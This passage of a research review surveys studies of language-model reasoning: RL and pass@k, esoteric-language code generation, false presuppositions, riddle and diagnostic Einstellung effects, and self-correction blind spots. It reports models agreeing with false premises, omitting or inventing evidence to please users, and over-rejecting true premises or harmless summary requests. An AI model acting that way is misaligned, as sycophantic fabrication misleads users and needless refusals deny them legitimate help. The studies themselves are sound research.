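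The two strongest models mostly avoided writing Brainfuck or Befunge-98 by hand. They wrote Python programs that generated the code, ran the result and corrected the generator. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted a handwritten Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a generator that produced a 24,500-character program, which passed all the tests. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python.

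Nobody told the models to write code that generates other code, and they had to work out how to express each operation in a language that has almost nothing in common with Python. A critic could still object that they never really left their training distribution, because they used a well-known technique to turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But if no recombination of familiar parts can count as leaving the distribution, the critic's claim becomes as hard to test as Howard's broad notion of interpolation. The objection is stronger against the claim that the models learned to think in Brainfuck, and the scores without generators support the objection there.

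### What separates successes from failures

A model can fail at a task made of familiar parts if it loses track of which steps remain. Liang and colleagues tested this by changing what Qwen3-4B wrote at each step. In the full version, each line repeated the current sequence and the remaining operations. In the reduced version, each line gave only the operation just carried out and its result, so the model had to look back to find what was left. The reduced version lowered average accuracy from 97% to 96% on three-step tasks, and from 85% to 68% on seven-step tasks. A coding agent can keep this kind of record in its files, but a model counting identical letters has no comparable record to use.

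Examples in the prompt help when they connect the new task to something the model knows. In EsoLang-Bench, three solved programs raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) reports more success with other rare languages. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in one of these, Pyth, which is derived from Python. They attribute the larger gain to Pyth's similarity to Python. In the random languages, the models already had plenty of examples, but they did better when given a description of the underlying structure.

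Feedback from running code helps only a model that can act on it. When Sharma and colleagues varied how many times an agent could run its programs on each problem, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems with more runs, but the weakest agents stayed near zero even with no limit. A written summary of Opus's strategy, with advice to build a generator and test it locally, made little difference to three weaker models. With a small library of Python functions drawn from Opus's work, which contained no solutions to the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. The functions handled tasks such as reserving memory cells and printing decimal numbers, so these two models could assemble programs from parts they had been unable to build themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 still solved almost no problems with the same library.

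## Can further training add abilities that the base model lacked?

Developers can also try to add abilities by training a model further. The model can clearly learn new things if the training text contains solutions by people or by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning is harder to judge, because the model learns from its own answers. If it never writes a correct answer to a problem, there is nothing to reward. Critics therefore suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

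In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If one answer out of eight is correct, it scores 2.65 and each of the others scores −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

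### Allowing many attempts

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the answers are independent and each is correct with probability p, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of getting at least one correct answer in 256 attempts is about 92% (1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92).

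On any one problem, a model with a higher p has a higher pass@k for every k. The order can reverse only in an average over several problems. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard, and training makes the model much better at the easy ones but worse at the hard ones:

| | p on easy problems | p on hard problems | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
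| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

The trained model solves almost three times as many problems as the base model on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solves nearly twice as many.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same reversal in real models when they compared them before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better when both had many attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation,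 in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new reasoning.

### Preserved, gained and lost

An average can hide which problems changed, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question. A question belongs to a model's observed support if at least one of its sampled answers passes the check. Support is preserved if both the original and the trained model succeed, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the original does. Most of the comparisons used between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question, and the one with OLMo 2 used 256. These are four of the eight trained models:

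| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

All eight lost more questions than they gained. For the larger models, though, both numbers are tiny compared with the number preserved.

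Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause losses. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k could never fall if training multiplied the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, at the expense of the wrong ones. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to small samples. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) When a model has a 1% chance of answering a problem correctly, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92.3% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same weights and can make the correct answer even rarer before training has rewarded it often enough.

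As a remedy, Zhou tried penalising the new model for departing from the original on any problem where eight answers from the original were all wrong. In three training runs, this improved on ordinary GRPO in both first-attempt accuracy and the number of problems solved in many attempts.

### Zero successes and zero probability

A model that fails 8,192 times in a row may still be able to solve the problem. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in 10,000, it has a 44% chance (0.9999^8192) of failing that many times in a row. The highest success chance reasonably compatible with n failures is the value of s that solves (1 − s)^n = 0.05. For n = 8,192, Wu and colleagues get about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. So 8,192 failures can rule out a success chance well above one in 2,700, but not a smaller one.

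Softmax gives every answer a positive probability, so strictly speaking, reinforcement learning cannot add an answer that was impossible before. These experiments used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, which excludes some answers, but changing that setting can restore them. It is more useful to ask whether training makes an answer likely enough to appear in practice.

The number of gained questions therefore depends on how many times researchers sample each model. In one set of graph-colouring puzzles from Wu and colleagues' tests, the original model solved none at the first attempt, while the trained one solved 88%. The original solved 41% with 1,024 attempts and 90% with 4,096. A user who makes only a few attempts would reasonably call this a new ability. Similarly, the trained model may still be able to solve a question counted as lost if it is given more attempts.

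### Longer training and faulty reasoning

*ProRL*, a 2025 study, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. It reported that the trained model solved problems the original had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash?*, which shares four authors with *ProRL*, tested the same series of models and found the 48 gains and 175 losses in the table. Some of the original model's failures were due to formatting. ProRL's training had included the puzzle collection used in the tests, so the trained model had learned the expected answer format, whereas the original often wrote fractions or lists in a form that the checking program rejected. Some gains remained after Wu and colleagues corrected for this. In BoxNet, a planning task, the trained model still led the original by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

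Another reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if the chain of thought was correct too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model outscored its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every k up to 1,024. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

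Another language model judged those chains and could make mistakes, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read chains of thought themselves for the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound chain in five out of six cases, leaving out one ambiguous case. Guessing also cannot explain the programming results, because passing a full set of tests by luck is almost impossible. So faulty reasoning probably explains part of the base models' lead in mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

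### Building new skills from old ones

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability comes from tasks where a model knows the individual steps but hasn't learned to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model what various functions do to a string of letters. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in turn. The model learned to handle new combinations, including chains of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual steps. Training on the same data by next-token prediction had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues explain in a blog post that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them either.

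A model pretrained on ordinary text may already know something about combining functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented language. Each rule replaces a letter with a string, such as b with dff, or turns the string back into the letter. The pretraining text contained only chains of single replacements. In reinforcement learning, the model had to shrink a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded for ending on the right letter in the right format. Harder problems took too many tokens to solve one replacement at a time, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if ae shrinks to c and bc shrinks to a, a model can go straight from bae to a.

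The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The researchers checked every step against the rules and found that the model first became better at single replacements, then started to use valid shortcuts and reused them on other problems.

For comparison, another copy of the model trained only on its own successful answers. It improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and most of its shortcuts were invalid. A successful answer can contain a bad step, and this method trains the model to repeat that step too. GRPO also uses failed answers, so it discourages steps that occur more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

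Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when Qwen3-4B had to simplify logical circuits. Before this training, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the token limit, but hardly any longer ones in 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts and always using at least one valid shortcut. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that its training had never required, simplifying "X or (Y xor Y)" to X. This shortcut is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false.

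These methods were new, but the models needed them only because of the token limit. With more tokens, the starting models might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. An entirely different approach may be harder to learn. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model an arithmetic in which random labels stand for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version of the model learned to work forwards from the start, another to work backwards from the result, and a third learned both methods. All three then had reinforcement learning on longer problems, and none developed a new method. The single-method versions levelled off at about 60% and 50%, while the third reached at least 95% because it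 learned which method suited which problem.

### Which conditions decide the outcome

For reinforcement learning to work, the model has to produce a complete solution at least occasionally during training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models could reliably carry out every step of a task and still fail to improve, because they never combined all the steps in a sampled answer. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start improving them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on a single AIME problem. A model that had first learned the correct derivation soon reached about 85% accuracy through reinforcement learning, while a copy that had not learned it stalled near 10%.

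The training problems also need to require combining skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to insert and delete items in lists and other data structures. Practice on single operations barely helped with sequences of operations, but practice on sequences improved both. *OMEGA* (2025) found that gains on separate mathematical skills rarely carried over to problems that required two of them. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

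What pretraining covered matters too. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raises pass@128 only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. This would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no gain in mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while experiments with invented tasks found one. In the invented language, the pretraining text also had to contain several shrinking steps in a row for the model to develop many shortcuts. When Abdulsalam and colleagues scattered the same number of steps through the text, the model developed hardly any.

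The same training procedure can have opposite effects on different tests. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model only on mathematics. Its pass@1024 fell on most mathematics tests but rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet. On a set of programming contest problems, adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change. Of the trained model's answers, 12.7% used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that training added new approaches, because an approach that the original model uses in 5% of its answers would be missing from a set of 16 answers 44% of the time.

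Most of these studies used models with at most 32 billion weights, because reinforcement learning is expensive. They show that reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of familiar steps, but not to what extent it does so in the largest training runs.

### Models that change their weights during use

All these models stop learning before anyone uses them, but some experimental systems keep training while they work on a problem. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) tested this on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate an unknown rule. For each puzzle, the system made extra training examples by rotating, flipping and otherwise altering the given pairs, briefly trained the model on them, and then had it answer. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53% on the public test puzzles, and accuracy was up to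 six times that of the same kind of model without the extra training. The system returned to the original weights before each new puzzle.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads a passage, writes out its implications, and trains on what it wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing implications that lead to better answers later. The model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, its accuracy on earlier ones fell.

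*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the single problem the user wants solved, and reports better solutions than any previously known for several problems, including one in mathematics. The problems have graded scores, such as the speed of a program, so a slightly better attempt earns a slightly higher reward. The model can therefore learn from its attempts long before one of them beats the best known solution.

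The weights of a model of this kind change during use, so what it learns can outlast the context window. The proof that a language model is a finite Markov chain assumes constant weights, so applying it here would require counting the weights as part of the state. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, that multiplies the number of states by up to 2^128,000,000,000. The number is still finite, and the architecture still limits what the system can compute. But the model's behaviour no longer depends only on its original training data, because the problems it meets in use also shape its weights.

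## Do models notice when a question's premise or their usual answer is wrong?

A model can have the knowledge and skills to answer a question and still go wrong by taking the question at face value. The user may have got a fact wrong, or the question may look like a familiar one but need a different answer. If critics are right that models cannot question assumptions, models should fail in both situations.

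### False presuppositions

A request for more evidence that the Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile contains a false presupposition, and a good reply would point out that it stands west of the river. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested six models on requests like this. They collected roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, most of them clearly true or clearly false, and turned each into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for a report. They also used one of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B, to classify each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or taking no side. Its classifications mostly matched those of human annotators in a sample of 397 replies.

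The models answered both with little or no reasoning and with a longer chain of thought. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning versions still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. The table shows how often three of them disagreed with a false claim, with each type of request paraphrased for the Sphinx:

| Type of request | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
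|---|---|---|---|
| Is it east of the Nile? | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| I've heard that it is. Tell me more. | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| Everyone accepts that it is. Give me more evidence. | 76% | 67% | 63% |
| I have good sources for this. Help me write an article. | 70% | 61% | 50% |
| Write a full report confirming it. | 59% | 63% | 30% |

Every row of the table uses the same claims, so comparing the rows helps to separate ignorance from compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16% of the false claims when the question was neutral, and in many of those cases it may not have known the facts. It failed to reject 41% when the wording was most forceful, and ignorance cannot explain the 25-point increase. Forceful wording also made the model agree more often with true claims, which raised its accuracy on those from 80% to 91%.

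The last two rows are harder to interpret because a user who asks for an article confirming a claim may want a persuasive essay, which a model can write without treating the claim as true. The third row doesn't have this problem. There the user only asks for evidence, and the three models still let 24% to 37% of the false claims pass.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, along with the reasoning behind them. In 57% of these, the model expressed some doubt in its chain of thought but still supported the claim. Usually it then made small mistakes while gathering evidence and built on them, which is partly a failure to correct its own errors. In 43% of the replies it left out or misrepresented evidence against the claim, and in about 12% it invented evidence. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that models treat agreement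 as what the user wants, and that training them to reach a single final answer pushes them towards a confident conclusion.

In real questions, the false premise is often harder to spot. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 questions with a false premise and 500 sound ones from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models answered both kinds equally fluently. When the researchers asked directly whether the premises were sound, four of the five models could barely tell the two kinds apart, scoring between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fifth, a 3-billion-weight model, scored 0.43 because it called nearly every question sound. Measurements of the networks' intermediate numbers separated the two kinds better than anything in the models' answers did, so the networks may carry some information about faulty premises that doesn't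 reach their answers.

### How much models differ

Language models vary widely in how often they accept false premises, even when they are similar in size. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, gave 110 questions with false premises to the small model that Apple builds into its devices. It answered 69% of them with high stated confidence. Three other models of about the same size did so for 26%, 13% and 7%. Differences in how the companies run these models may explain part of the gap.

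Apple's model gave inconsistent answers when it was making things up. Pandey and colleagues had it answer each question several times and withheld the response if the answers disagreed. This reduced confident made-up answers from 75% to 3% in their test, but required more computation. The method works without access to the model's weights, and the model doesn't need to be able to recognise a false premise.

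Larger models vary just as much on questions that make no sense. BullshitBench is a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms from fields such as law, medicine and physics but have no coherent meaning. In results described by Arena, a site that compares models, the share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time until late 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 rejected 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released months later, rejected 91%. OpenAI's models improved from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4.

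Gains this large between successive models suggest that developers can train this ability. Three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Results were less favorable on Anthropic's own test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos Preview rejected 80% of false premises, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

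More reasoning didn't reliably help on the nonsense questions, and it made results worse for most model families outside Anthropic. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given, so a model with more time uses it to construct an answer. This fits with the small gains Sathyanathan and colleagues found. A chain of thought can help a model recall where the Sphinx stands, but recalling facts can't answer a meaningless question.

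### The cost of objecting too often

Every question in BullshitBench is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) examines how making models more suspicious affects their answers to ordinary questions. It compares plain answering with methods that have a model look for false premises first. Some only add an instruction, while others list a question's premises and check each one. On four sets of questions, the methods that caught more false premises generally did worse on questions whose premises were true.

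The weak point was checking facts. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check the premises of questions about cancer, it rejected 93% of the false ones but also 67% of the true ones. Web search barely changed this, and reasoning made it reject even more true premises. It did better on simple facts about people and places, rejecting 94% of the false premises and 24% of the true ones when it could search the web.

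The harm this does depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. Suppose 1,000 questions have one premise each, 130 of them false, and a checker performs as Gemini did on the cancer questions. It would catch 121 of the 130 false premises and wrongly reject about 585 of the 870 true ones. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results to match the 13% rate, answering directly scored best overall.

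A sample of 100 questions gives only a rough estimate, and false premises are probably more common when laypeople ask about medicine or law. The weighting also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although a patient who acts on a false belief about cancer may be harmed more than one who is corrected unnecessarily. But the result does expose a flaw in tests that contain only faulty questions, because a model can do well on them by objecting readily, even if it can't tell false assumptions from true ones. The Apple model accepted most false premises and answered nearly all of the sound control questions, yet it refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text.

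### The Einstellung effect

A sound question can also mislead a model by resembling another question. Psychologists call sticking to a practised solution when the problem calls for another the Einstellung effect. In Abraham Luchins's classic experiment, published in 1942, people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, they could fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems of this kind, they got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still worked, but 23 − 3 was much simpler. Many people who had practised the long method kept using it.

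*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that experts are especially likely to get stuck on a familiar approach, because deep knowledge makes them see problems more rigidly. A language model might be expected to get stuck in the same way, since it has read far more standard problems and solutions than any expert.

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles the chance of winning, and many web pages explain why. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that several models still recommended switching in an altered version where the contestant should stay. It also reports that models that didn't use a chain of thought did worst on well-known probability puzzles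 that had been disguised but kept their structure.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *The Riddle Riddle* with 30 pairs of riddles. Each pair has an original and an altered version that keeps the form and nearly all the wording but has a plain, literal answer. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left.

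Nine models answered every riddle ten times. For comparison, 100 people each answered six riddles on paper, three of each kind. Fascendini and colleagues accepted any answer that resolved the riddle logically, even if it wasn't the intended one. These are the results for four of the models, the average of all nine, and the people:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |
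| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models did worse on riddles altered to remove the trick, while people did better. In 90.8% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles, they answered as if there were still a trick.

To test whether memorization was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But a model that has memorized a riddle doesn't have to give the old answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet one mostly failed on the altered versions while the other mostly succeeded.

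Expecting a riddle to have a trick is a reasonable guess, because people who ask how something is possible usually mean that it is puzzling, and most riddles on the web do have a trick. GPT-4's preference for common words was a similarly reasonable guess when it misread a cipher. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that models have reason to expect a trick, but reply that a solver still has to check whether each riddle needs one. The people in the study saw the same misleading form and usually did check.

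A more serious limitation is that none of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt required one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore cover only almost immediate answers. Reasoning models might notice the missing trick if they worked through the riddle first.

### One changed fact in a diagnosis

A test of diagnostic skill shows that reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the evidence that distinguishes two similar diseases, which changes the correct diagnosis.

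In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He and a relative have both had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered version, he has previously had a deep vein thrombosis instead, a blood clot that can break loose and travel to the lungs. Everything else is the same, including the relative's history. The correct diagnosis is now a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, but Chen and colleagues' baseline model still diagnosed a collapsed lung.

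Their main measure, the bias trap rate, covers only the pairs in which a model got the original case right. It is the share of those pairs in which the model then repeated the original diagnosis for the altered case. Of the 15 language models they tested, along with two systems of cooperating agents, these are three of the best known, with counts per 100 pairs:

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
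|---|---|---|---|
| Original case right | 54 | 54 | 42 |
| … then repeated the old diagnosis | 28 | 33 | 18 |
| … then found the new diagnosis | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| … then gave some other diagnosis | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Bias trap rate | 52% | 61% | 43% |

The models were told to reason step by step, and some, such as DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive evidence. In the rest, it mentioned the evidence but either didn't follow it up or explained it away.

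Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger expectations and are therefore more likely to miss counter-evidence. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5 had a high trap rate, but it also got both cases right more often than any other model tested without special assistance. A low trap rate can mean only that a model gives a different wrong answer. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a trap rate of 37% but got both cases right in only 3% of pairs.

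The cases were also hard, because Chen and colleagues picked ones in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. Even the best of these models got only about half of the unaltered cases right. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% of them valid, but no physicians took the test, so we don't know how often doctors would make the same mistake.

A more structured procedure helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B list the patient's findings separately from its first guesses, look up evidence that would distinguish the candidate diseases, and check what each disease should have caused. The model got both cases right in 20% of pairs, up from 12%, and its trap rate fell from 43% to 38%. Adding notes and worked examples from earlier cases brought these figures to 24% and 34%. The procedure also gave the model access to medical literature, so some of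 the improvement may come from better information.

### When the question rules out the default answer

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, obtained a very different result. They wanted a way to test part of the debate over whether models can leap to new theories. They tested whether a model can abandon its default answer when the question states constraints that exclude it. The default answer is the one the model gives when nothing in the input rules it out.

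Their smallest problem describes a signal that passes through three stages. The first and last stages have one possible state each, and the model has to work out the states of the hidden middle stage. There is also an operation, here called the shuffle, that rearranges the middle states. The problem states these rules:

- Shuffling right after the signal arrives in the middle stage makes no difference.
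- Shuffling just before the signal leaves the middle stage makes no difference.
- Shuffling twice puts every state back where it was.

The simplest design that fits has one middle state and a shuffle that does nothing. Two further requirements exclude it: the shuffle must do something, and the middle stage can have at most three states.

Call the state where the signal arrives p. By the first rule, the shuffle leaves p in place. The shuffle must move something, so it sends some other state q to a different state r, and by the third rule it sends r back to q. Since p stays in place, r can't be p. The middle stage therefore needs at least three states. Three is also the maximum, so the only possible structure is one where p stays in place and q and r swap.

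```
Default:    first stage → [ p ] → last stage            shuffle does nothing
Correct:    first stage → [ p   q ⇄ r ] → last stage    shuffle swaps q and r
```

The correct answer contains two states that the signal never reaches and that nothing in the observations suggests. A random pick from all the designs that obey the three rules and have up to four middle states would be right 3 times in 25. Shi and colleagues also used larger problems, where the chance of guessing correctly was as low as 6 in 10 billion.

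They defined the default using Kan extensions, a mathematical construction from category theory that fills in missing parts of a structure using only the given data. In the small problem, this gives the single state. A model's own default might be different, so they also gave the models each problem without the requirements that ruled out the default. As a further check, they replaced those requirements with one that called for the default answer.

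Fourteen models gave 13,300 answers to problems that excluded the default, and only one of these answers was the default. That figure alone proves little, because a wrong answer of any other kind also avoids the default. The table shows results for eight of the models on the basic set of problems:

| Model | Gave the default when nothing excluded it | Gave the correct answer when the default was excluded |
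|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 97% | 95% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 78% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3% | 0% |

The first three models provide the clearest evidence. They nearly always gave the default when they could, solved 159 of the 162 main trials that excluded it, and passed all 54 trials that called for it. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, the only two models that answered without a reasoning trace, also avoided the excluded default, but almost all their answers broke one of the rules. The open reasoning models seldom broke a rule, and most of their failures came from reaching the token limit. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four models, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

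### Obeying a constraint and noticing one

The override test shows that a model can depart from its default answer when the question requires it. It doesn't show that models notice on their own when a default is wrong, because they were told explicitly that the shuffle must do something. Shi and colleagues point out that they supplied the constraints and the form of the answer.

The other tests contain no such statement. The patient's history lists the blood clot among many other items, and nothing marks it as the reason to drop the obvious diagnosis. The altered egg riddle mentions five people but includes no warning that the familiar answer no longer applies. When a question has a false presupposition, the model has to recall the conflicting fact without being asked, because the fact isn't in the prompt.

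This difference probably explains much of the gap in the results, though the tests also differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues used invented words and abstract structures, so the default answer in their test was just the simplest one, whereas the riddles' usual answers are common online. The models that did well on the override test also reasoned at length, which the riddle experiment didn't allow. A cleaner comparison would give reasoning models the same altered riddles and patient cases, with and without a sentence pointing out the decisive change.

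That sentence would have to be specific. In Wang and colleagues' study, a general instruction to look for false premises made the models reject true premises along with false ones, because it didn't identify which premise to doubt.

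## Do models correct their own errors and give up refuted hypotheses?

A model that writes out its reasoning also makes assumptions of its own. A mistake early in a chain of thought can make the answer wrong unless the model later rejects what it wrote.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has the knowledge and does not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" into the model's answer. In the other, those words are in the user's message. The two prompts differ only in the marker that shows where the model's turn begins. The model in Tsui's example ends its answer without comment in the first version, but explains at some length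 that 1 + 1 is 2 in the second.

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it by how often the model still reaches the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's text) / (success rate when it is in the user's text)

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of users' errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%.

The benchmark contains 286 trivial errors like this one, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with a mistake planted in the solution, and 448 mathematics problems with mistakes that language models actually made. Across 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models corrected the same errors when a user appeared to have made them, so lack of knowledge cannot explain these gaps.

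These figures don't estimate how often models overlook mistakes in ordinary use, because the experimenter supplied the errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so the blind spot could account for a fairly small share of the mistakes real users see.

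### "Wait" and the training data

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less. Tsui suggests that models have learned from ordinary text that people usually follow such words by reconsidering what they just said, so a correction becomes a likely continuation.

The examples that developers use for training after pretraining may explain why models don't write "Wait" unprompted. Tsui counted words of this kind in such examples. In five widely used collections of instructions and responses, the typical example contained none. In two collections of reasoning models' output, the median counts per example were 30 and 170. People who write example answers for training mostly write polished ones, so their answers rarely include a mistake followed by a correction.

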